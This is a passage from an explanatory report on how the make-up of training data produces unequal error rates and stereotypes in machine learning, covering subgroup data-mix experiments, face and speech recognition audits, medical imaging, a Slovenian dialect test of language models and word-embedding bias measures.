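| Skin lesion images | Benign or malignant | Patients aged 55 and over; under 55 | 0.20; 0.13 |
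| Goodreads book reviews | Star rating | History; fantasy | 0.07; 0.02 |
| Online course records | Whether a student earned a certificate | Secondary education or less; more than secondary | 0.14; 0.07 |
| Census records | Income above $50,000 | Women; men | 0.02; 0.21 |

Only the CIFAR photographs come close to p = 1/2. With that exponent, doubling a group's examples removes 29% of the loss that depends on its own count. With an exponent of 0.02, doubling removes about 1%, and the formula would give a group making up 10% of the population 10.4% of the sample. The exponents also differ between groups in the same dataset, although the derivation assumes they are equal. The fits were also unstable, because quite different values could describe the same results. The 19% figure therefore illustrates the principle and is not a target for real datasets.

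In the fitted formulas, how much one group's data helps another also varies by dataset. In the CIFAR photographs, a group's loss depended almost entirely on its own count, so pictures of vehicles helped little with animals. In the skin images, younger patients benefited from everyone's data, but older patients benefited only from their own. In the reviews, course records and census data, the total count generally mattered more than the group's own count.

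### Experiments that change a group's share

Rolf and colleagues kept the size of each training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, repeating each test ten times. Overall loss on the CIFAR photographs rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. On the skin images, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Between those extremes, overall loss hardly changed, but the losses for individual groups often changed considerably. In the other three datasets, even extreme mixes harmed overall performance less, although the best mix always included some of each group.

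More data was not always better, either. The full collection of skin images combined several studies. One of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Without SONIC in the training data, the probability that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

A small pilot can help a developer choose how much of the training data should come from each group. Rolf and colleagues tested this on the Goodreads data by fitting their formula to 2,500 reviews from each genre and using it to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower loss for the worse-served genre than either equal numbers or population shares, and it did not raise the overall loss. But the recommended mix varied widely depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. For a new set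 of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a group's share of the training data will matter. They trained models on part of each of four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, skin lesion images, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each pair of groups, they then prepared 11 more training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the main experiments, they used these sets to retrain only the model's last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of an input into an answer.

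The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all of its retraining data came from them or none did. But the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none of them. Three common explanations did not consistently predict such differences: the group was scarce in the original training data, the model was already inaccurate on it, or it had an unusual ratio of positive to negative cases. For instance, X-rays showing medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original data, yet increasing their share brought no improvement.

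The better predictor was how far apart the model places two groups internally. A network converts each input into a list of numbers before it produces an answer. Alloula and colleagues compared those numbers for members of two groups who have the same correct answer, such as men and women who are both ill. They used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the groups' chances of landing in any one region. It runs from 0, when the groups are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. In the blood test example, 40% of the ill patients in the larger group score between 50 and 70, but none of the ill patients in the smaller group do, so the distance is 0.4.

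They proved that a small distance, ε, limits how much the mix can affect a group's accuracy. If two models share the same internal numbers but have last layers retrained on different mixes, their accuracy for the group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. When ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy is equal, changing the mix can change the group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A large distance doesn't guarantee that the mix will matter.

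In the simplest example, the model had to classify coloured digits as odd or even, which depends on the digit but not its colour. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green ones. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when that group was scarce, but changing the share of red digits made almost no difference.

On the X-rays, skin images and comments, groups that were further apart were also more sensitive to their share of the training data. The relationship held when the researchers retrained whole models or trained new ones from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. The effects in those tests were up to ten times as steep as in the last-layer experiments, which therefore probably understate how much a group's share matters when a developer trains a model from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed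 the groups closer together inside the model, sensitivity fell. But sensitivity was already very low, so this is only weak evidence that distance causes it.

For demographic groups, the distances were usually small. Alloula and colleagues also adapted two large models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each. Balancing the X-rays by scanning procedure or camera view raised average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. They caution that their categories were coarse, so a model insensitive to the overall share of non-White patients could still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group.

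### Small samples and wrong proportions

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, call the effect of a small sample "sample size bias" and the effect of wrong proportions "underrepresentation bias". They tested both with three datasets, five kinds of classifier and six measures of the difference between groups.

When the full data contained a large disparity, models trained on small or lopsided samples tended to show a smaller one. A developer who checks for discrimination using an early model trained on a small pilot sample could therefore underestimate it. Measures that combine false alarms and missed cases were more reliable than measures of only one kind of error.

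Zhioua and colleagues also report that adding people from an under-represented group typically widened the gap when the new records followed the same unequal pattern as the old ones. Balancing the numbers of favourable and unfavourable outcomes worked better. The wider gap seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' income experiment, where a larger training set narrowed the gap in missed high earners. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole dataset, while Zhioua and colleagues added members of one group. If most of that group's records show an unfavourable outcome, adding more may teach the model to expect that outcome for its members.

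### When the group is missing altogether

The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, described earlier, most directly challenge the view that having too few examples causes discrimination, because removing a disadvantaged group from the training data usually did not widen the gap significantly. How widely this result applies depends on how they tested the models and what they measured.

They left the test data unaltered. Otherwise it would have contained nobody from the missing group, and models that had learned wrong labels would have been marked correct for repeating them. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) takes a similar precaution by testing all its models on one fixed, balanced set of images.

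The test data is a random sample of the original dataset, so if the original labels undervalue a group, a model scores well by undervaluing it too. Some of the tests were also too imprecise to detect a moderate effect. In the German credit data, the gap between younger and older applicants averaged 7 percentage points but typically varied by 13 points from one run to the next, so a finding of "no significant change" there is weak evidence that the gap stayed the same.

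The number of people left after a removal also matters. In the income data, removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap, even though it cut their share of the training data from 32% to about 9%. The version of the dataset that Rolf and colleagues used had 10,771 women available for training, so more than 2,000 remained, which is probably plenty for a simple model. The result suggests that a low share can be harmless when the group still has thousands of examples, but it is weak evidence about a group with only 30.

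The main measure counts missed positive cases but ignores false alarms, so leaving a group out of the data can look beneficial. When Ceccon and colleagues removed unmarried people from the income data, the model recognised 37% of high-earning unmarried people, up from 29%. Only 7% of the unmarried people in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of the married people. A model trained without unmarried people had probably not learned to predict lower incomes for them.

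Ceccon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that counts both kinds of mistake. The gap for unmarried people still narrowed, but removing a group's examples now widened the gap significantly in three of the eight settings instead of two. The additional setting was photographs of skin conditions on dark skin. The effect also depended on the kind of model. When all the women were removed, the share of high-earning women that the model recognised fell from 53% to 41% with the simple model the paper mainly reports, and from 54% to 34% with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

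These findings don't support the claim that under-representation is usually the main cause of discrimination. In most of the settings Ceccon and colleagues tested, what the models learned from one group carried over to the other, which fits the small distances between demographic groups that Alloula and colleagues found. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups to test models before using it to train them. They also warn developers not to treat the findings as a reason to neglect inclusion.

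### Wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels did the most damage when the data also contained strong proxies, meaning details that reveal who belongs to a group. A name on a CV or a person's browsing history can be a proxy for gender. The researchers measured the strength of the proxies by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other details. They scored its guesses from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

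The next table shows the gap before and after they switched every favourable label of the disadvantaged group to an unfavourable one.

| Data and groups | Proxy strength | Gap with original labels | Gap with all favourable labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1.00 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 points | 63 points |
| Community crime rates, by race | 0.98 | 33 points | 67 points |
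| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 8 points | 55 points |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 0.69 | 17 points | 15 points |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 points | 9 points |

A model can treat a group differently only if it can identify the group's members. With strong proxies for membership, it learns that the unfavourable labels apply to one group and makes the resulting errors only on that group, whereas with weak proxies it makes them on everybody. A steady gap between groups can therefore hide a loss of accuracy for both. In the reoffending data, the gap stayed about the same after the labels were switched, but the model's balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 55%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model had become nearly useless for both groups.

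Removing the detail most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the gap in the income data. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, removing one made hardly any difference.

Removing every proxy, however, would also remove some that help. In the blood test example, a detail that revealed a patient's group would let the model use the correct cut-off for each group and stop making mistakes about the smaller one. Whether a proxy helps or harms a group depends largely on whether the group's labels are right. Label bias also occurs when no one adds it on purpose, as in a health-care algorithm that a later section describes.

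### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

If a developer cannot collect more data, she can give more weight in training to the examples she has from the underrepresented group. Importance weighting multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the sample, each of its examples gets a weight of ten. Oversampling has much the same effect, because it shows the model the scarce examples more often. A third method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to make the highest loss of any group as low as possible.

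These methods also help to separate the two mechanisms, because they change which group a shared rule favours but add no new information. Counting ten patients ten times each does not provide as much evidence as a hundred patients would, and it gives anything unusual about those ten patients ten times the weight. Reweighting should therefore help when the model does badly on a group because the shared rule favours the majority, but it should help much less when the group's sample is too small, and may then make the model less stable.

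Rolf and colleagues compared the methods across the same range of group shares. On the two image datasets, training for the worst-off group lowered individual groups' losses more than oversampling did. It also lowered the overall loss at some extreme mixes, such as when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. Importance weighting had little effect on the course and income data and made predictions worse on the Goodreads reviews. Rolf and colleagues did not try worst-group training on those three datasets because it does not easily suit the kinds of model they used there.

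The methods helped most when one group was very scarce, and little once the mix was good. Part of their value therefore came from making up for a poor sample, which they did less well than a better sample would have. Rolf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to get the mix right at the start. They prove that, for a fixed model, almost any weighting scheme can be replaced by a different mix of examples and different weights that estimate the same average loss with less random error.

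Other researchers disagree about how much rebalancing helps. Alloula and colleagues review several studies in which it made models much fairer and others in which it had no effect or did harm. In their own experiments, some of the groups with the worst initial results hardly improved when they got a larger share of the data. This is a problem for methods that assume a badly served group will benefit from more attention. Developers most need methods for reducing discrimination when the training data is small or lopsided, but Zhioua and colleagues found that the methods worked less well in those conditions.

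Training for the worst-off group can also lower accuracy for everyone else. In the blood test example, it would set the cut-off at 60, which gives both groups an error rate of 10% and raises total errors from 20 to 100 in every 1,000 patients. The problem can be worse when the data about one group are noisy. Suppose the recorded details are so uninformative about one group that even the best model is wrong about 30% of its members. Minimizing only the highest error rate then does nothing to push the other group's error rate below 30%, even if it could be reduced to 5% without increasing errors for anyone.

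## Error gaps measured in face recognition, speech, medicine and dialect

A system may make more mistakes about a group because its training data held too few examples of that group. The mistakes may also arise because the group's photographs are darker, its recordings noisier or its cases harder to judge. Companies rarely release the data behind their products, so in most tests researchers can measure the gap but have to infer its cause. In a few experiments, researchers changed the training data themselves to test its effect.

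### Software that guesses gender from a face

In the best-known measurement, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classed each person's skin as lighter or darker. The programs mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The pattern held among South African members alone, so differences between countries' photographs could not explain it.

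The companies had not published their training data, but it may have resembled the public image collections of the period. According to The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021), only 30–40% of the photographs in the two largest archives showed women, and only 5% of the recorded skin colours were "dark".

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Such quick progress makes it unlikely that these faces are inherently hard to classify. Microsoft had expanded its training data but also changed the classifier, so the second test doesn't show how much the data contributed.

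People often cite *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which is a different technology from the one it tested. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the American standards institute NIST. They set out to measure the same kind of gap in software that identifies people.

### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match links photographs of two different people, while a missed match is a failure to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, so if the software gives higher scores to photographs of different people from one group,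 that group will have more false matches.

Whether a missed match or a false match matters more depends on the use. When someone unlocks a phone, a missed match means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect, and a later section describes arrests that followed from such errors.

A search compares one photograph with a whole database, so small differences between groups add up. If the database holds N people and each comparison has a probability FMR of a false match, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it gives at least one false match is

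1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The chance that a search returns a false match is close to N × FMR, the number of people in the database times the false match rate per comparison, when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives an example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second, with no false matches across groups. If an operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of them in the database, roughly 200 searches from the first group and 8 from the second will return a false match. Some algorithms don't follow this formula, and their chance of a false match per search stays about the same as the database grows.

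### What NIST found

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

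False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and rates were also higher for children and elderly people. Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

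Photograph quality seems to matter most for missed matches. In the mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In the border photographs, which are taken more hurriedly, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results from 2025, a camera can cause such a gap by underexposing dark skin or by photographing very tall or short people at an awkward angle.

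False matches occur even with excellent photographs. NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. It adds that a group's similarity scores can be too high because the training data contained too few of its members. These explanations are compatible, since a network trained on few faces from a group has fewer examples from which to learn what distinguishes them.

Wide gaps persist in some newer software. Grother reports that a March 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, a Slovak company, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. But such gaps are not inevitable. Even in 2019, Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false matches between groups in search algorithms from several developers.

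### Does a developer's home region matter?

If training data causes the gap, algorithms from companies that collect faces locally should do best on local faces. Grother and colleagues found some support for this. Most algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China had low rates, sometimes lower than for White faces. Because all the algorithms processed the same photographs, neither poor picture quality nor a natural resemblance among East Asian faces can fully explain the high rates in the other algorithms.

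Grother repeated the observation in 2026, using an algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk as an example. Innovatrics' low rate for Polish men is also consistent with it, though one company is weak evidence.

A developer's home region is still only a rough predictor of an algorithm's error gaps. The reversal appeared in only some Chinese algorithms. NIST treated a developer's location as a proxy for training data that it had not examined, and it did not try to establish causes. Chinese developers may also have tested and adjusted their software more on Chinese faces, which would lower the error rate without any change in the training data. Location also does not explain why algorithms from many countries produced more false matches for women than for men.

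### The British police search tool

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police were using to search custody photographs. The laboratory used pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups. The testers ran some searches with the person in the database to count missed matches, and others without the person to count false matches.

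With no threshold, the tool ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database. The next table gives the results at two thresholds.

| Group | False matches at 0.8 | Missed matches at 0.8 | Missed matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
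| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, so the entire gap was in missed matches. At 0.8 the tool rarely missed anyone, but Black women had about 25 times as many false matches as Black men. A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. The sample included only 60 Black women, and the margin of error puts their false match rate at 0.8 between about 5% and 15%.

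The software made more false matches for Asian people than for White people but missed fewer true matches. This would be expected if it gave higher scores to all pairs of Asian faces, whether or not they showed the same person.

The age results differ from NIST's. People aged 42 and over had a false match rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. This may be because only a quarter of the database's images showed people over 40, which left fewer possible lookalikes for older people. That explanation doesn't apply to sex or ethnicity, because the laboratory had balanced the database for both.

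The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, 29% of these candidates would be White men (about 69% of arrests in the figures it used), 27% Asian men (about 7%) and 9% Black women (about 1%). Asian men and Black women would appear far more often than their share of arrests, although White men would still be the largest group because police search for them most often.

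According to the British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the tool finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the database. The laboratory got that success rate at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are wide. Police also search about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the laboratory did, which could produce more false matches at the same threshold. Trained staff have to check each candidate by eye and look for other evidence before acting.

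A higher threshold gives police fewer potential suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system after a more accurate version had this effect.

The results of the same laboratory's 2023 test of a different product, made by NEC, also depended heavily on the threshold. MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, noted that the differences by race, age and gender were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. False matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56, and a significant imbalance between groups appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

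The Cognitec test covered one algorithm, and the laboratory did not examine the training data, so it did not establish what caused the gap. The software was also out of date. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In February 2026, a British minister said that the government had bought a replacement that police could use at settings with no statistically significant bias (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026).

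The laboratory also tested an algorithm from the French company Idemia, intended for a planned national face-matching service. Over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones in any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Software can therefore match faces without a measurable gap between groups, at least on good photographs, but comparing finished products doesn't show whether better data or better design is responsible.

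### Balanced face data does not guarantee equal accuracy

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 models on sets with different shares of men and women. Equal shares did not produce equal accuracy, or even the smallest gap in accuracy between the sexes. Something other than the number of women in the data must therefore contribute to the gap.

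In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that models trained only on African faces had smaller gaps between racial groups than models trained on a balanced set. This is clear evidence that the composition of the data affects the gap, and evidence against aiming for equal numbers from each group. It fits the formula given earlier for dividing a training set between groups, in which a group that is harder to learn needs a larger share.

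### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate. They add up the words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divide by the number of words spoken. If someone says 20 words and the software gets two wrong, leaves out one and inserts one, the rate is 4/20, or 20%.

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. All five systems did worse on Black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35%, compared with 19% for White speakers.

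Even when the researchers compared short phrases that Black and White speakers had said in identical words, the error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers. This suggests that the systems mainly struggled with pronunciation and rhythm, rather than with unfamiliar words or differences in topic. Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely reason was a shortage of recordings of Black speakers. Errors were also more common for people who used more features of African American English.

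Regional accents and recording conditions may account for part of the gap, because the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC, the White speakers lived in California, and the recordings came from separate projects. The companies' training data was not public, so the researchers could not check their explanation directly. The results describe software that is now more than six years old.

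In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in Speech-to-Text Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained a speech recogniser on three sets of audiobook recordings that differed only in the proportion read by women. The proportion had little effect overall, and it mattered less than how well the particular voices in the training set matched those in the test set. Audiobook readers speak clearly and in a fairly standard way, so the result may not apply to a dialect that is largely missing from the training data.

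### Chest X-rays

In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a group's share of the training data matters. They trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays from two large public collections. They set the proportion of women in the training sets to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and kept the number of images the same. They then tested each model on men and women separately.

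The models generally did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented in the training data. The effect was largest when that sex was missing, but it also appeared with a 25 to 75 split. It held in both collections and with three network designs. The researchers changed only the mix of patients, so the mix must have caused the change in performance.

Balancing the training data does not necessarily make performance equal. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?*, varied the balance in the same two collections and found that some gaps remained. One possible reason was that breast tissue can obscure the lungs in an X-ray, but the gaps persisted when the researchers cropped the breasts out of the images. The models' performance on each sex also differed strongly between the two collections. Weng and colleagues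 concluded that features of the datasets mattered more than anatomy.

In the 2025 experiments described earlier, Alloula and colleagues found that balancing X-rays by gender mattered less. One reason may be that they mostly retrained only a model's last layer, while Larrazabal and colleagues trained whole models. The degree of imbalance also matters. Moving from no women to half women in the training data can make a large difference even if moving from 40% to 50% makes almost none.

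### A Slovenian dialect

Large language models show a similar gap between standard languages and dialects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from a test in Standard Slovenian and in Cerkno, a dialect from western Slovenia. *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLMs* (2024) explains that for each question, the model reads a sentence and picks the more likely of two possible causes or effects. Guessing therefore scores 50% on average. The dialect test has 500 questions.

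| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Stanford HAI understates the drop when it describes several models as losing close to half their accuracy. Mistral Medium 3.1 answered about 266 of the 500 dialect questions correctly. Guessing would get 250 right on average and could easily get 266, so the model may have understood almost nothing useful. GPT-5 kept more than three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

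Both versions contain the same questions, and the models could handle the reasoning in Standard Slovenian, so harder reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop. Stanford HAI notes that dialects differ from standard varieties in spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and that training data rarely includes them. Even GaMS, a model built for Slovenian, scored 82% in the standard language and close to 50% in the dialect, so more text in the standard language doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap.

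The test is limited as evidence about training data. Stanford HAI did not measure how much Cerkno text each model had learned from, and it gives no score for people who speak only Standard Slovenian, who might also find the dialect difficult. The questions come from an English set that has been public for years, so models may have seen versions of them in training. If that exposure helped more with the standard version, it would exaggerate the gap. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025. DeepMind also measured a gap between American dialects in its Gopher model, discussed next with the AI Index 2022.

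Two other comparisons in the same report bear on whether locally built systems do better. On a set of Arabic tests, a model from the company Arabic.ai scored 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81, but Arabic.ai had helped develop the evaluation. In a public comparison covering more than 20 Indian languages, American models took the top places, led by GPT-5.2. A developer's location seems to be no more reliable a guide to performance for language models than for face recognition.

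### How well each case isolates the data

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence, from strongest to weakest, and not by how serious the errors are. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the training data. Tests that compare several systems on the same photographs, or one system on the same questions or phrases, are weaker but rule out some rival explanations. Tests of a single finished product are the weakest, however large the gap they find.

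| Rank | Case | What it rules out | What could still explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest X-rays with different shares of women | Image quality, anatomy and task difficulty, as causes of the change in performance | Other features of the datasets, for gaps that remain after balancing |
| 2 | NIST's results for Chinese and other algorithms | Photograph quality and facial anatomy as complete explanations | Design, testing and tuning by the developers |
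| 3 | Slovenian dialect questions | Differences in the reasoning required | Inherent difficulty of the dialect, or prior exposure to the standard questions |
| 4 | Identical phrases in American speech | Differences in word choice | Regional accents and recording conditions |
| 5 | *Gender Shades* and the 2019 retest | Differences between countries' photographs, and any fixed limit on accuracy | Changes to the classifiers made alongside changes to the data |
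| 6 | The British police search tool | Unequal numbers of each sex and ethnic group in the search database | Training data, software design and similarity between faces |

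## How lopsided associations in data become stereotypes

A system can be equally accurate about two groups and still repeat stereotypes about one of them. Language and image models learn which words and pictures tend to appear together, so they learn to link "nurse" with "she" in the same way they link "Paris" with "France".

### From co-occurrence to association

Developers train a language model to predict text. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gives every possible next word a probability. During training, the lower the probability it gave to the word that came next in the training text, the larger the penalty.

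Suppose that only "she" or "he" can come next, and that "she" does so in 70% of the training sentences. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the right word's probability, the average penalty is

−0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportion in the data. It would do so whether the 70% came from the real share of women among nurses, the habits of a few novelists or a mistake in collecting the text.

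Models also apply such links to sentences that were not in the training data, because they represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector or word embedding. *Speciesism in everyday language* explains the process with the sentence "please put the knife on the table". The software hides "knife" and learns to predict it from the words on either side. "Fork" often fits the same gap, so training moves the vectors for "knife" and "fork" close together. If writers use "nurse" near much the same words as "she" and "her", the vectors for these words move closer together too.

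### Measuring associations between words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised a way to measure these links. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as "female" and "family". Their version uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of comparison words, A and B, the association score is

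s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a stands for each word in A and b for each word in B. A positive score means that w is closer to the words in A. The test then compares two further sets of words, X and Y:

effect size = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

In one comparison, X was eight men's names and Y was eight women's names. A was eight career words, including "salary" and "office", and B was eight family words, including "home" and "wedding".

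Here is the calculation with two names from each set and invented scores. John scores 0.10 and Paul 0.06, so both are closer to the career words, while Amy scores −0.10 and Joan −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.08, which differ by 0.16. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.082, gives an effect size of about 1.9. The highest possible value is 2.

For the real comparison, Caliskan and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had derived from 840 billion words of web text. The effect size was 1.81. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 names into two sets of eight, and fewer than one in a thousand would produce so large a difference. People who took the original psychological test showed an effect size of 0.72. That figure describes variation between people, while 1.81 describes variation between words, so the higher number doesn't show that the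 text is more biased than people are.

Some of the associations are accurate, and these are examples of historical bias. Caliskan and colleagues used the vectors for 50 occupations to predict the percentage of women in each, and the predictions correlated at 0.90 with American labour statistics for 2015. Other associations don't correspond to any such fact. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. If a company rated film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words, a review could get a lower score just because it mentioned a character with an African American name.

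The pattern extends beyond English. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applies translated versions of the test to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and to web text in 75 languages. It reports stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries, although what people publish in a language may differ from what most of its speakers believe. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing such associations to their sources in the training text.

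### A century of text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared vectors trained separately on text from each decade of the 20th century. They averaged the vectors for words such as "he" and "him", did the same for "she" and "her", and calculated

bias = distance from the men's average − distance from the women's average

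A positive value means a word is closer to the women's average. The scores' meaning was fairly stable over time, with −0.05 corresponding to an occupation whose workers were about 12% women in any decade from 1910 to 1990. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score for occupations moved towards zero as women entered more of them.

Garg and colleagues then tested whether the text reflected who did each job or who people thought did it. They compared the bias in vectors from modern news articles with census figures and with online workers' ratings of how strongly each occupation was stereotyped as male or female. Each measure predicted the bias on its own, but when the researchers used both together, the ratings still predicted it and the census figures added nothing detectable. The text therefore seems to match common beliefs about jobs more closely than actual employment. The online workers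 may not have been typical of Americans, but the result suggests that historical inequality in employment explains only part of the association.

Stereotypes can also change without disappearing. In text from 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". After the 1960s, women became more closely associated with words about intelligence, but their association with words about appearance showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues warn that rankings of single words are unreliable. The Asian surnames they used were mostly Chinese, and they left out Black Americans because Black and White Americans share too many surnames.

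They also studied 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words about terrorism were closer to words about Islam than to words about Christianity, and the gap grew after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Newspapers report attacks but rarely ordinary Friday prayers, so even if every article is accurate, a model trained on them may learn about a religion mostly from stories about violence.

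### Identity words in abusive comments

Over-representation in one context can cause mistakes as well as stereotypes. Suppose developers train a toxicity classifier on 100,000 labelled comments, of which 10% are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 500 comments, and 350 of those (70%) are abusive because people on the site mostly use the word as an insult. A classifier that relies on individual words will then treat "gay" as strong evidence of abuse.

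In the sentence "I am a gay man", no word other than "gay" is much evidence of toxicity either way, so this classifier would give the sentence a 70% chance of being abusive. Early toxicity classifiers did flag harmless sentences like this one.

All the labels in this example are correct, so relabelling the comments would not help. Collecting ten times as many comments from the same site would not help either, because 70% of those containing "gay" would still be abusive. The developers would have to add 3,000 harmless sentences containing the word to bring that rate down to the average of 10%.

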